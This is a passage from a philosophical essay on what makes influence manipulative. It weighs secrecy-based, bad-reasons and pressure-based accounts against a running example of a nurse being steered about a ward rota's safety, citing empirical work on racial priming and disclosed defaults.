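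Bělohrad also argues that when a victim sees what is happening and still can't resist, the influence is really coercion. This might fit a few extreme cases, but it doesn't fit Shlomo Cohen's example of the attractive sales representatives whom drug companies send to doctors. The doctors know why the companies chose these people, yet the pleasant attention still seems to affect what they prescribe. The companies clearly haven't coerced them. Some mild manipulation therefore seems to be open, and a definition that requires secrecy leaves it out.

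Klenk also argues from the case of a car salesman who tells a buyer to imagine what his colleagues will think when they see him in the car. If manipulation must be hidden, a buyer who sees through this tactic has not been manipulated, even though the salesman did exactly what he would have done to a more gullible customer. Klenk thinks this view wrongly makes manipulation depend on the buyer rather than the salesman. He adds that it would make victims partly to blame for failing to notice manipulation, and would encourage governments to educate the public rather than restrain manipulators.

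These objections are weaker than the open cases. We can say that the salesman tried to manipulate the buyer and failed, and blame him for trying. It also doesn't follow that victims are at fault, just as a burglar is still to blame even if a better lock might have prevented the burglary.

The view also faces the opposite problem, because plenty of hidden influence is harmless. Klenk mentions a patient who doesn't notice the influence of a nurse assisting in an operation, and Shlomo Cohen mentions a customer who doesn't tell a shopkeeper why he wants something. Susser and colleagues' full definition can exclude both cases, because neither the nurse nor the customer is exploiting a weakness. But the definition then depends heavily on what counts as exploiting a weakness. They think it plausibly manipulative for a cafeteria to put healthy food at eye level, because the placement uses a bias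 and is meant to work outside people's awareness, but they don't object to nutrition labels. Dana's wish to belong is harder to classify, because it may bias her reading of the error report but may also make her listen when a colleague warns her about a mistake.

### Whether it is enough that the manipulator could deny it

Whitfield sometimes falls back on the weaker requirement that the manipulator have "plausible deniability" about his intentions. On this view, an act can be manipulation even if the intention behind it is fairly obvious, as long as the manipulator can plausibly deny it.

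Noggle asks to whom the denial must be plausible, and how plausible it must be. He also doubts that deniability explains the right cases. Besides the Willie Horton advertisement, he discusses the "Daisy" advertisement of 1964, which showed a child counting a daisy's petals just before a nuclear explosion and insinuated that Barry Goldwater would start a nuclear war. Everyone knew that both advertisements were trying to win votes, so he asks why it should matter whether their makers could have denied it.

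Whitfield has a better answer to this than Noggle allows. The makers of the Horton advertisement could not plausibly deny wanting votes, but they could deny appealing to race, which is what people object to. The answer works less well for the Daisy advertisement, because its appeal to fear was plain, and it doesn't work at all for Mike, who has nothing to deny.

A deeper problem is that an appeal can be deniable without being hidden. Fus-Holmedal (2025), in *Linguistic Plausible Deniability*, discusses a driver who asks a police officer whether they can "take care of the ticket on the spot". If the officer objects, the driver can claim to have meant paying the fine by card. The officer might not believe this and still have trouble proving that the driver was offering a bribe.

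Berstler goes further in *Non-Epistemic Deniability*, arguing that a speaker can have deniability even when everyone knows what she meant. The denial need not be plausible, as MIT's *Why bother with plausible deniability?* puts it. At a faculty meeting, Lucy glares at her rival Michael and says she knows that nobody would ever dream of breaking confidentiality. Her colleagues may all understand that she is accusing him. But many groups allow indirect hostility as long as it is polite on the surface, and others are not supposed to acknowledge it openly. Michael would break that rule if he said the accusation hurt him.

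Dana could easily be in Michael's position. She may know well what Paul is hinting at, but if she challenges him, he can deny it and she will look touchy. Berstler recommends answering such remarks with equal skill rather than calling them out. Dana might say that nurses so widely admired must have looked closely at the error counts, and ask Paul to show her the counts too.

Paul therefore wrongs Dana by making his appeal deniable, since that makes it hard for her to answer. But this wrong is different from the one that made the hidden-influence view attractive. The best argument for that view was that people can't allow for an influence they don't know about, and Dana knows about this one. Whitfield's reply extends the definition to more cases, but it gives up that argument to do so.

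We also can't use deniability to tell a calculated hint from an innocent remark. If Dana accuses Paul of playing on her wish to belong, he can deny it just as plausibly in version 4, where the denial is true, as in version 3, where it is false. Fus-Holmedal notes that a speaker may realize a remark is deniable only after someone challenges it, so even a smooth denial is poor evidence of a plan.

Many deniable remarks are kind. Berstler describes someone who avoids a friendship by saying they are really busy just now. Both people may understand what this means, but the excuse still spares the other person's feelings. Whitfield can call this manipulation because he doesn't think manipulation is blameworthy by definition. But then something other than deniability must make Paul's hint objectionable.

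### Whether naming an appeal disarms it

Susser and colleagues say that once people know someone is trying to influence them, they take that into account when deciding. This suggests that naming the appeal is a simple remedy. Relevant evidence comes from political campaigns and from research on defaults, the options people get if they don't choose anything else.

Listeners can use deniability too. Fus-Holmedal points out that coded language protects a politician's supporters from seeming racist, even to themselves. Mendelberg, who studied the Horton advertisement, based a theory of campaigning on a similar idea in *The Race Card* (2001). In her account, many white Americans resent Black people but also accept a norm of racial equality. An implicit appeal can stir the resentment without bringing the norm to mind, but once voters notice the racial content, they reject the appeal. The theory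 predicts that explicit racial appeals will fail and that exposing an implicit one will weaken it, as Jesse Jackson's criticism seems to have done in 1988.

Later experiments have not supported this prediction. In *The "Race Card" Revisited* (2006), Gregory Huber and John Lapinski reported two experiments with more than 6,300 people. Participants tended to reject explicit racial messages, but implicit messages were no better than explicit ones at making racial resentment influence their opinions on policy.

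Nicholas Valentino, Fabian Neuner and Matthew Vandenbroek reached a similar result in *The Changing Norms of Racial Political Rhetoric and the End of Racial Priming* (2018). In their survey experiments, explicit racial language made people's racial attitudes influence their political opinions at least as much as implicit language did. Many people recognised that a message was racially hostile, but it no longer angered or disturbed them.

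Valentino and his colleagues think norms have changed, so Mendelberg could have been right about 1988. This is plausible, but it can't easily explain Huber and Lapinski's findings, which came out two years before Barack Obama's election and a decade before Donald Trump's. The safest conclusion is that noticing an appeal weakens it only if the listener minds being open to that kind of appeal. Pointing out Paul's hint might weaken it if Dana would be ashamed to judge patient safety by who admires her, but it might do very little if nurses on her ward regard loyalty as a virtue.

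Studies of defaults test disclosure more directly. In *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged* (2015), George Loewenstein and colleagues asked people to complete a hypothetical advance directive, a document recording what treatment they would want if they became too ill to say. Some forms had options for prolonging life already selected, and others had options for comfort already selected. The researchers told some people about the default before they chose, and told others afterwards and let them revise their choices. The default still had an effect in both groups.

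Hendrik Bruns and colleagues found much the same when real money was involved. In *Can Nudges Be Transparent and Yet Effective?* (2018), they set a default contribution towards reducing carbon emissions, and people gave more than they did without one. The researchers told some participants that the default might influence them, told others what it was for, and told a third group both. None of these disclosures significantly changed the default's effect.

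These results count against the idea that people can automatically correct for any influence they know about. They also suggest that these defaults don't meet Strudler's condition, because the defaults don't work *only* through ignorance. Shlomo Cohen makes a similar point with placebos, which can help patients even when doctors tell them that the pills are placebos.

Still, experiments on defaults are only a rough guide to what would happen with Dana. People may keep a default because it saves effort or because they take it as a recommendation. The choices in these experiments also didn't affect anyone's friendships or reputation. If Dana found out that Paul was playing on her wish for admiration, she might resent it and trust him less about everything else.

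### Whether disclosure makes an influence legitimate

Whether disclosure weakens an influence is a separate question from whether it makes the influence legitimate. Jackson's criticism may have weakened the Horton advertisement, but it did not excuse the people who made it, because they had disclosed nothing themselves and had hoped that nobody would notice.

Conversely, a disclosed influence can remain just as effective and be legitimate. Suppose a patient learns that her form is preset to comfort care, thinks about it, and leaves it alone because comfort is what she wants. The default hasn't undermined her autonomy. But another patient might read the same notice and leave the form alone because she doesn't know how to correct for the default's influence on her. An experiment that counts only final choices can't distinguish the two patients.

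Research by Mary Steffel, Elanor Williams and Ruth Pogacar suggests that the second patient's problem is common. In *Ethically Deployed Defaults* (2016), they found that disclosure alone did little to weaken defaults, and that getting people to spell out their own preferences did more. So respecting another person's autonomy may take more than admitting to influencing her. Before telling Dana what anyone else thinks, Paul could ask her to write down what would convince her that the rota was unsafe.

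Openness also does not always make people feel better about an influence. The philosopher Allen Wood, whom Klenk quotes, finds advertising that manipulates people without deceiving them "more appalling than reassuring". If an advertiser can tell people exactly how he is working on them and still succeed, they may reasonably feel more helpless than if he had tricked them.

Suppose Paul told Dana he was mentioning those nurses because he knew she wanted to be one of them. She could then object or ask him to stick to the error counts, which was harder when he only hinted. But her wish to be admired would be no better evidence about the rota than before. Paul would now be about as honest as he is in version 2, so any remaining objection would have to be to the kind of reason he gave her or to the pressure he was putting on her.

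## The view that manipulation gives people bad reasons or makes them miss good ones

Some philosophers think the fault in Paul's hint is that it gives Dana a poor reason, whether or not he hides it. On their view, a manipulator gets someone to think, feel or decide worse than she otherwise would, and secrecy is just a common way of doing it.

### From bad reasons to mistakes

Claudia Mills gave one of the simplest versions in 1995. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, she says that a manipulator knowingly offers bad reasons disguised as good ones, or faulty arguments disguised as sound ones. Mills adds that manipulators treat reasons as "causal levers", caring only whether a reason works, and that a bad reason may work better than a good one.

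In *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, Barnhill objects that some manipulators don't offer reasons at all. A homeowner bakes cookies before showing her house because the smell will make buyers more eager to bid. Barnhill thinks this is manipulation, although a smell isn't an argument. But a baker who puts hot cookies in an open window isn't manipulating passers-by, because the smell of a cookie is a sensible reason to buy one.

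Robert Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996) handles both cases by looking at the target's state of mind. Noggle compares beliefs, desires and emotions to levers that each have an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the relevant ones. Desires should match what a person thinks she has reason to do, and emotions should draw her attention to what matters most. Someone acts manipulatively when he tries to move a lever away from its ideal setting. If a friend describes starving children vividly so that you give their suffering the weight it deserves, she is moving your emotions towards the ideal. Noggle calls this "non-rational counselling" and doesn't regard it as manipulation.

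Barnhill accepts most of Noggle's account but adds a condition about self-interest, which matters for appeals to what a listener stands to gain or lose. In one of her fictional cases, Dick Cheney persuades George W. Bush to invade Iraq by telling him that he is the kind of man who makes tough decisions. Bush is insecure and needs to see himself that way. In another, Karl Rove tells Bush plainly that looking tough will get him re-elected. Winning an election is a terrible reason to invade a country, and Rove knows it, but Barnhill thinks he is only giving information and advice. She concludes that manipulating people means making them fall short of ideals in ways that typically don't serve their own interests, or probably won't in the circumstances.

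This condition might clear Paul, because Dana really would gain something by agreeing with the nurses people look up to. Barnhill could reply that craving approval usually serves people badly, even if it helps Dana this time. But we could also describe Dana's motive as a sensible concern for her career, and then the reply fails. The condition applies less clearly to Paul than to Cheney and Rove. It also doesn't account for Dana's patients, who would suffer most if she were wrong.

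Noggle later extended his account into a broader theory, set out in 2020 and again in 2025, that manipulation is influence that works by inducing a mistake. The mistake may be a faulty belief or emotion or, when the manipulator uses pressure, a choice against the target's own better judgement. Noggle thinks manipulation is bad because mistakes are bad. The Stanford Encyclopedia questions whether this explains why people often experience manipulation as a violation. The doubt seems justified, because Dana could make the same mistake about the rota by misreading a column of figures, and she would then have nobody to resent.

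### Influence that does not follow reasons

Moti Gorin thinks a manipulator can use good reasons. He defines manipulation as a process of influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons". The clearest example in *Reasons and the Wrongness of Manipulation* is a man who plans to tell an outrageous lie in two months. Until then he gives his victim sound arguments and sensible advice so that she will trust him. Everything she comes to believe during those months is well supported, but Gorin thinks the man is already manipulating her.

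Gorin contrasts the liar with someone who argues in good faith. An honest arguer who realizes that his argument is unsound will normally stop, even if his listener accepts it, because he wants her to be convinced for the right reasons. The liar only wants her trust, and would drop his good arguments if they stopped producing it. Similarly, if Paul would have mentioned the nurses even if he thought they were poor judges of safety, as long as Dana admired them, then he chose his remark for its effect on her and not for its value as evidence.

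This test may count too many acts as manipulation. Gorin also describes Carlos, who tells his boss that her reorganisation of the company was brilliant. Carlos believes it, but he would have said it anyway to stay in her favour. Gorin counts this as manipulation. But many people give sincere compliments that they would have given even if they didn't believe them, and most of these seem harmless.

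On Gorin's account, a person with a good motive can still be manipulating someone. A doctor may describe an operation by its survival rate rather than its death rate because she thinks the patient needs the operation and knows this wording will get him to agree. She wants him to do what he has good reason to do, but she chooses the wording only because it works. Paul might likewise be sure the rota is safe and want Dana to know the truth, and still manipulate her into believing it.

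Massimo Renzo, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia also quotes, defines manipulation as intentionally interfering with people's efforts to respond to their reasons for action, so that they do the wrong thing or do the right thing for the wrong reason. Renzo thinks that a manipulator exploits a person's ability to reason rather than bypassing it. Dana, for example, is reasoning when she looks for flaws in the error report, and some of her questions are good ones, but her wish to belong has prompted them.

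Renzo writes about action, but his idea extends naturally to belief. Dana is trying to find out whether the rota is safe, and Paul interferes with that effort even if the rota is safe, because she would then be right for the wrong reason.

### Bad in fact, or only in the manipulator's eyes

These philosophers disagree about whose standard to use in judging whether a reason is bad or a state of mind is faulty. Mills, and Noggle in 1996, use the manipulator's own. Jason Hanna thinks the reason or state of mind must actually be bad. Barnhill uses the manipulator's ideals in her definition but thinks ordinary usage is inconsistent on this.

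Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, explains how Noggle reached his position. Noggle doubted that there is an objective standard for every emotion, since reasonable people disagree about whether a slight calls for anger or annoyance. He also rejected the target's own standard, because a speaker often doesn't know what it is and so couldn't tell whether he was manipulating her. He was left with the speaker's standard, which has the advantage of making manipulation resemble lying, since a liar tries to get others to believe what he himself thinks is false.

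Werner's counterexamples make Noggle's account hard to accept. A racist school principal talks down to a student from an oppressed group because he thinks she ought to be afraid of people like him. He is moving her emotions towards what he considers ideal, so on Noggle's account he isn't manipulating her. Another of Werner's characters, Egon, thinks that other people are in their ideal state when they are serving him, so his selfishness would let him flatter and deceive them without counting as a manipulator. The account can also condemn decent behaviour. If professional habit leads the principal to treat the student with more respect than he thinks is good for her, the account seems to imply that he is manipulating her.

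An objective standard has an awkward result too. Two people might reflect seriously and agree that a certain influence would improve one of them. If both are mistaken, then by that standard one has manipulated the other, even though neither saw anything wrong. In 2018 Noggle suggested using the manipulator's standard to judge whether a person is guilty of manipulation, and an objective one for questions of public policy, such as whether doctors may steer their patients' choices. Werner replies that "manipulation" would then have two unconnected meanings, and that other people would still struggle to tell who was guilty.

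Whether Paul is manipulating Dana can depend on which standard we use. Suppose he sincerely thinks that a loyal nurse ought to trust her colleagues' rota. On Noggle's 1996 account he isn't manipulating Dana when he plays on her loyalty, but on Hanna's he is, if loyalty is in fact a bad reason. Now suppose Paul thinks that the admired nurses know nothing about safety, when in fact they have studied the figures closely. He is then giving Dana good evidence that he believes is worthless.

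It seems best to keep both standards, judging whether Paul has led Dana astray by whether the reason was in fact bad, and how much to blame him partly by what he thought of it. Egon's case shows that blame can't depend entirely on what a person believes, because people can be at fault for holding beliefs that suit them. In version 3, the calculated hint, Paul is ready to deny what he is doing, which suggests that he knows Dana's wish is a bad reason, so both standards count against him.

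### Whether a stake can be a good reason to believe

All this assumes that the wish to belong is a bad reason for believing that the rota is safe. Evidentialists, who think that only evidence can be a reason for belief, can argue that it is, because Dana would gain just as much by agreeing with the admired nurses if the rota were dangerous. Since her gain is equally likely either way, under Bayes' rule it shouldn't change her odds that the rota is safe, though the nurses' *judgement* may be evidence.

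Rinard (2018) argues in *Equal treatment for belief* that the same general principles should govern what we believe and what we do. If the benefits of an action can be reasons for doing it, the benefits of a belief can be reasons for holding it. She imagines a patient who is much more likely to recover if she believes, against the evidence, that she will. An evidentialist has to tell her to be pessimistic. Rinard agrees that evidence usually gives us a reason to believe something, but she thinks this is only because true beliefs are usually useful.

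Some evidentialists reply that the patient should *get* herself to believe that she will recover, perhaps by taking a pill, though she still shouldn't believe it. Rinard objects that nobody could follow both pieces of advice. Others say that the patient should only *try* to believe. Rinard answers them by imagining hundreds of miners trapped in each of two mines. A billionaire will rescue the miners in each mine only if their captain believes that the number of stars is even. Captain Merriweather tries to believe it and succeeds, while Captain Bellwether tries and fails, and his miners die. Rinard thinks the evidentialist view gets this case backwards, because it implies that Bellwether did everything he should have done and that Merriweather ended up with a belief he shouldn't have.

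The example shows that it can be good to have a belief without evidence. An evidentialist can admit this and still say that saving the miners is no reason to think that the number of stars is even. In *Against the New Evidentialists* (2015), Rinard doubts that any argument could convince everyone who starts out disagreeing with her.

Dana's case doesn't depend on who is right. On Rinard's view, her standing might be a reason to believe that the rota is safe, but a weak one. The benefit of being right is far greater, because a false belief could lead her to stop double-checking drug charts. The two views are more likely to differ where a mistake would do little harm and the belief matters a lot to a relationship. Piller (2016), in *Evidentialism, Transparency and Commitments*, discusses how people treat the same evidence about someone's character differently when that person is their friend.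 If friends are sometimes right to do this, evidentialism is false.

### Why persuaders conceal the stake

People openly tell each other to take a job because it pays well, but rarely to believe that a bridge is sound because the belief would make them popular. A fact about deliberation discussed in Shah's *A New Argument for Evidentialism* (2006) may explain the difference. When someone asks herself whether to believe something, that question gives way to the question of whether it is true. Philosophers call this transparency, because people look through the question about belief to the facts.

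Shah uses transparency to defend evidentialism. As Yamada sets out the argument, something can be a reason for a person to believe a claim only if it could lead her to that belief in the way that a premise does when she is deliberating. If deliberation about belief always turns into deliberation about the facts, only what bears on the facts can play that role. A critic might accept the psychological point and still deny that all reasons for belief must work as premises. Sullivan-Bissett and Noordhof (2019), in *The transparent failure of norms*, also reject one common explanation of transparency, which appeals to a norm that beliefs should be true. But to explain why persuaders hide appeals to a stake, we need only the psychological point:

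1. When Dana considers whether to believe that the rota is safe, she finds herself considering whether it is safe.
2. Her standing among the nurses has no bearing on that.
3. If Paul openly offers her standing as a reason to believe, she will therefore usually set it aside.
4. Her standing can still affect which evidence she looks for and how hard she tests it.
5. Paul will therefore usually do better to bring her standing to mind without mentioning it, while giving her something that looks like evidence.

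The conclusion is an inference, because Shah's argument is about what can be a reason for belief, not how persuaders behave, and the fourth step comes from research on motivated reasoning.

Rinard would dispute the third step for some beliefs. She thinks a person might believe in God because it gives her life meaning, or might believe out of loyalty that a friend is innocent. If so, an open appeal can work. People do tell each other to have faith in a brother because he is their brother. It would be much odder for Paul to say, "Believe that the error rate is low, because we are friends," when Dana can look up the error rate.

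Rinard also imagines someone whose family will break up unless she believes in God. She goes to church and spends time with religious people, knowing that she will encounter apparent evidence there and come to believe. On Rinard's account, the evidence causes her belief, but her family is her reason for it. Dana could respond to an open appeal in the same way, by choosing to hear only from the rota's supporters. A stake can therefore influence what someone believes even when the appeal to it is open. But Dana would still need something that looked like evidence, and she would have to bias her inquiry deliberately. A nurse who wants to think of herself as careful would find that uncomfortable, and Paul's hint lets her avoid the discomfort.

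People also don't always give up a belief when they learn that it has an irrelevant cause. Rinard mentions a philosopher who remains a firm Kantian even though she knows she is one only because she chose the university that offered her more money. If Dana has already made up her mind, Paul may lose little by admitting what he did.

So the explanation holds only in a weaker form. An openly stated stake is rarely much use as a premise for a claim that people can check, so persuaders have a motive to hide the stake. They have other motives too, such as avoiding responsibility for what they say. Barnhill's two cases illustrate both points. Rove can be open because winning an election is a reason to *do* something. Cheney also wants Bush to act, but he could hardly say, "Invade Iraq, because you need to feel tough." He has to keep quiet because Bush wouldn't want to admit to the motive. Transparency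 can't explain his silence, since he isn't trying to change a belief about the facts.

### Keeping quiet without being convinced

The cost of losing friends can be a good reason for Dana to say nothing about the rota, even though it is no evidence that the rota is safe. In deciding whether to speak up, she can compare that cost with the good she would do:

probability that the rota is unsafe × good done by speaking up if it is > social cost of speaking up

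Suppose the good of speaking up about an unsafe rota is 4, and her friends' displeasure counts as 3 against speaking up. She should then speak up if she thinks there is more than a 75% chance that the rota is unsafe. If she gives the error report its full weight, she will put the chance at 80% and speak up. If her wish to belong makes her play down the report, she will put it at about 67% and stay silent. She has then counted her friends' displeasure twice, once as a reason not to speak and once, without realising it, as if it were evidence that the rota is safe. A nurse should presumably value protecting patients at much more than 4, but double counting would still distort her decision.

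This helps with version 2, in which Paul says that the team will be hurt if Dana doubts the rota and admits that this doesn't show it is safe. On Mills's definition, Paul isn't manipulating her, because he hasn't disguised anything. On Noggle's 1996 account, whether he is manipulating her depends on what he is trying to do. If he wants Dana to raise her doubts in private, or to put them kindly, he has given her a good reason to do that. If he hopes that sympathy for the team will make her believe the rota is safe, he is trying to move her belief away from what he himself regards as ideal. His honesty doesn't change this, though it makes it easier for her to resist.

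For these philosophers, then, the trouble in version 2 is that Paul may be using a reason for tact as though it were a reason for belief. It can't be that he hides the stake. Rinard could allow that the team's feelings count for something even as a reason for belief. But Paul has at least told Dana what those feelings are, so she can weigh them against her patients' safety.

In version 3 Dana can't easily do that. Mills's definition also fits this version less well than it first appears to, because the experienced nurses' opinion is a decent reason. The other accounts better explain what he does wrong. On Noggle's account, he tries to make her give too much attention to something that matters less. On Gorin's, he picks those nurses for their effect on her. On Renzo's, he interferes with her attempt to find out whether the rota is safe. Renzo's account seems the most useful, because it explains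 why Dana could still complain if the nurses turned out to be right.

### True evidence that the persuader leaves out

Version 1, in which Paul simply shows Dana the error counts, looks innocent on all these accounts. It might not be if he has left something out. Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, defines "rational manipulation" by five conditions:

1. The persuader wants to convince a listener of some claim.
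2. The persuader thinks that the claim is true and that there are good reasons for it.
3. The persuader knows of some true information that the listener might take as important evidence against it.
4. The persuader deliberately leaves this out, for fear that it would mislead the listener.
5. The listener has no compelling reason to expect the omission.

Suppose another ward tried the same rota and gave it up after a month. Paul is sure that an unrelated staff shortage was the reason, but he expects Dana to blame the rota, so he doesn't mention the other ward's trial. The figures he shows her are accurate and he believes what he tells her. This makes him better than Daphne, who used true statements to convince Charles that a closed shop was open.

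Mills's definition doesn't cover this case, since Paul offers no bad reasons. He would also say that he is keeping Dana's beliefs close to the truth, so he probably doesn't count as manipulative on Noggle's 1996 account either. But Dana is trying to judge the rota on all the evidence she would consider relevant, and Paul is stopping her. An account like Renzo's can explain what is wrong with this, which is a strong point in its favour.

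Breakey argues that such a persuader fails to respect the listener's autonomy in several ways. Dana hasn't agreed to hear only one side, and Paul is more convincing because he seems to be giving her the whole story. Breakey says Paul's approach fails a "sunlight test", because it wouldn't work if Dana understood what Paul was doing. Paul also treats her as unable to weigh the evidence properly, and takes over a judgement she is entitled to make for herself.

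There are practical objections too. Dana may hear about the other ward later and lose confidence in both the rota and Paul. He may also be wrong about the staff shortage, and by not discussing it with her he loses the chance to find out. Her wish to belong makes the omission more dangerous because it gives her less reason to look for what he left out.

Breakey thinks persuaders can emphasise the evidence they find most important and leave things out when time is short. But hiding an awkward fact in the small print still counts as suppressing it. The same selection of facts could therefore be fair or manipulative, depending on why the speaker made it. Breakey also accepts that someone might be justified in withholding evidence in a rare, high-stakes emergency, but not merely because the listener would end up with a true belief.

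The fifth condition is the hardest to apply to Paul. People expect a salesperson to give only one side, so a salesperson who does so isn't rationally manipulating them. Dana knows that Paul designed the rota and might expect him to defend it, but she might also expect a colleague to be frank about anything that could harm patients. Breakey thinks rational manipulation is possible when expectations conflict like this, and gives the example of buying a car from a best friend who sells them. Paul could settle the matter by telling Dana that he is giving her only the case in favour, so she knows to ask someone else for the case against.

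## The view that manipulation is pressure on a person's attachments

Dana could have all the evidence and know exactly what Paul is doing, and still find it hard to disagree with him because of what she would lose by doing so. Some philosophers think putting a person in this position can be manipulation, even if nobody has hidden anything from her or given her a bad argument.

### The patient who wants to keep a doctor's goodwill

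An early example comes from a 1986 book on informed consent by Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. A doctor makes it clear to a patient that refusing a drug will upset the doctor. The patient still doubts that taking it is the best course, but he feels intimidated and agrees because doing so seems likely to improve their relationship. He could have refused, though it would have been awkward. The doctor has neither coerced him nor persuaded him with reasons, and Faden and her colleagues call this manipulation.

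The example suggests a scale of pressure, with rational persuasion at the bottom, coercion at the top and manipulation in between. Most defenders of the view think pressure short of coercion is only one way to manipulate someone, and that trickery is another.

The view easily accounts for peer pressure, guilt trips and the other open tactics that are hard to explain on the hidden-influence view. For example, a threat to end a friendship unless one gets one's way is often called emotional blackmail. The threat has to be open, because it has no effect if nobody notices it.

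But Shlomo Cohen's *An Elusive Concept* (2025) shows that the amount of pressure can't distinguish manipulation from coercion. A gang member threatens to beat you up unless you hand over your shoes. A rich man who likes toying with people offers you a million dollars for your shoes. The offer may be much harder to refuse than the threat, but only the gang member is coercing you.

In 1978, in one of the first philosophical papers on manipulation, Joel Rudinow paid more attention to what the pressure is aimed at. He first said that manipulators use deception or pressure, or play on a supposed weakness. He then decided that pressure is manipulative only when the manipulator aims it at a supposed weakness that will leave the target unable to resist. On this account, the doctor manipulates the patient if he counts on the patient being unable to bear a doctor's displeasure.

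However, "weakness" is a misleading word for much of what manipulators use. The philosopher Patricia Greenspan points out that they can exploit politeness, sympathy and a sense of responsibility, which people may be glad to have. The loyalty to her team that makes Dana easier to pressure also makes her a good colleague.

### Whether the terms are fair

Greenspan thinks manipulation, when it is wrong, sets up unfair terms of social exchange, and she compares it to price-fixing. People reasonably let each other's reactions affect what they do, and a manipulator abuses this to take more than a fair share of control over someone else's choice.

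What counts as fair depends on the relationship. We give teachers some licence to feign enthusiasm for a subject, and friends some licence to steer us out of a bad mood. A doctor has less licence to use displeasure to persuade a patient, because the patient is entitled to the doctor's goodwill whether or not he takes the drug. A husband who says he will be upset if his wife stops taking her heart pills may put more pressure on her than the doctor put on the patient, without doing anything wrong.

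This account also explains why people can have a complaint about pressure even when they see through it. Greenspan describes a boss who presents unpleasant tasks as favours, on the grounds that he could have assigned worse ones. In a similar case that a student reported to her, employees had to talk as if they had volunteered. Everyone may know what is going on, but nobody can discuss it openly, so the pressure is hard to challenge. Paul's deniable hint in version 3 puts Dana in the same position.

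The complaint is weaker when the terms were already unfair. Greenspan is more forgiving of an employee who hides whose idea it was and so gets a boss to adopt a good idea, if the boss would never have listened otherwise. If Paul were a junior nurse whom Dana habitually ignored, we might judge his hint less harshly.

### Reporting a cost and creating one

Cohen gives the example of someone who says, "If you don't accept that job offer, I will leave you!" Depending on the couple and the moment, this could be a reminder of what the choice will cost, an attempt at manipulation, or a threat. To tell such cases apart, it helps to ask what the speaker has done to the cost. Suppose that Dana's friends' displeasure would really count as 3 against speaking up about the rota. Paul could do any of four things:

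1. He *reports* the cost. Dana had put it at 1, and he correctly tells her that it is 3.
2. He makes it more *vivid*. She already expected a cost of 3, but he describes her friends' disappointment until she gives it a weight of 5.
3. He *exaggerates* it. He says her friends may never speak to her again, and she comes to expect a cost of 6.
4. He *creates* more of it. He tells the team that anyone who questions the rota is attacking them, and the cost really does rise to 6.

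In the earlier example, speaking up about an unsafe rota was worth 4. Evidence could get Dana to speak up only when Paul simply reports the downside of doing so. In the other cases, she would stay silent even if she were certain the rota was unsafe.

Reporting a bad consequence leaves Dana better informed. Making it vivid could be fair if she had been giving her friends' feelings too little weight, but here it makes her give them too much. Exaggerating it is ordinary deception, so we don't need a theory of pressure to object to it. The pressure view is most useful when the persuader creates the consequence. Once Paul has turned the team against doubters, he can truthfully tell Dana that they will be angry with her, but he is responsible for their anger.

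People can also give someone a stake in a belief by being kind. A social movement might invite young people to a three-day retreat in a remote place, where they listen to talks, discuss the movement's ideas and make close friends. The organisers want everyone to feel supported and inspired. But if these friendships depend on sharing the movement's ideas, anyone who later changes her mind stands to lose her friends. The people with the most status at the retreat are also those who know the ideas best, and friends from home who might disagree are far away. The organisers needn't have planned this pressure, since they could arrive at it just by repeating whatever wins the most converts.

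This differs from a threat because the retreat makes people better off at first. Someone who gains ten friends there and loses them when she leaves the movement may end up no lonelier than if she had never gone, but she is less free to reconsider the ideas than she was before. The fault is making the friendships conditional on agreement, and the organisers could largely correct it by inviting critics and staying friends with people who leave.

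Some philosophers would say that creating a stake manipulates a person's situation, not the person. Noggle recounts Rudinow's example of Smith, who wants a bed in a psychiatric clinic. When the admitting officer refuses, Smith climbs a water tower, and the police talk him down and bring him back. He fooled the police, but he only left the officer with no good alternative to admitting him. Claudia Mills prefers to reserve the word "manipulation" for influence on a person's attitudes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, this distinction may be unclear, because someone who threatens to withdraw his friendship both changes his friend's options and works directly on her feelings.

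### How pressure could change a belief

The main difficulty in applying the pressure view to belief is that pressure can get people to act immediately without changing what they believe. The patient takes the drug without changing his mind about it. A threat can't make Dana believe that the rota is safe any more than a billion dollars could make someone believe that the earth is flat.

Pressure might change Dana's belief indirectly, by affecting what she attends to. Greenspan says pressure introduces "distracting influences" into a person's deliberations. If Dana keeps thinking about her friends' reactions while she reads the error report, she may skim the worst pages or put the report down.

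Pressure could also work through what people say aloud. Greenspan mentions faculty meetings where everyone has to announce their vote before a secret ballot. She objects that this makes dissent harder, but it can also make what people say less reliable as evidence for others. If pressure from the team would make the experienced nurses profess support whether or not the rota was safe, their support is no evidence that it is safe. If Dana takes them at their word, her confidence will still rise from 20% to 33%, as in the earlier calculation, and the pressure will have misled her even though nobody pressured her.

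If Dana tells the team that she supports the rota, her wish to be honest gives her a motive to believe it. But if the pressure is heavy, she may not come to believe it. Greenspan expects that employees who have to talk like volunteers will become suspicious and roll their eyes. Someone who knows that she spoke under pressure can attribute her words to the pressure and keep her doubts. Pressure therefore seems more likely to change a person's belief when she doesn't realise how much it has affected her. If so, the pressure view can explain open manipulation of what people *do*, but it has to be combined with part of the hidden-influence view to explain how pressure changes what they *believe*.

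### Whether giving in is weakness of will

Noggle thinks that manipulation works by inducing mistakes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he identifies the patient's mistake in this case as weakness of will, which philosophers call akrasia. The patient thinks it would be better to refuse, but gives in to escape an awkward moment. On this account, pressure and trickery would both work by inducing mistakes. The account also fits the annoyance people often feel with themselves afterwards.

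Cohen doubts that people who give in to pressure are always making a mistake. In one of his examples, a couple are discussing whether to take the family camping. The partner who wants to go calls out to the children, "Who wants to go on a camping trip?", and they cheer. The other partner now correctly judges that going would be better than disappointing them. This looks like manipulation by pressure, but the partner who gives in shows no weakness of will. In another example, someone can't bring himself to choose, although one option is clearly best by his own standards. A friend badgers him until he shouts the right answer.

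Cohen also thinks some readiness to give way is a virtue. Other people may see things we miss without being able to explain them on the spot, so a sensible person sometimes yields even when the argument alone wouldn't require it.

The camping trip is a convincing counterexample. Noggle could reply that the first partner has only manipulated the situation, as Smith did with the admitting officer. But that reply would also apply to a threat to end a friendship, which is the sort of pressure his theory is supposed to explain.

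His idea applies better to how people handle evidence. Dana may think she ought to read the error counts tonight, but put it off because she dreads what they could mean for her friendships. She is then acting against her own judgement, and may keep a belief she would have given up if she had read them. Weakness of will would explain how pressure on her actions can affect her beliefs.

### What the public regards as manipulation

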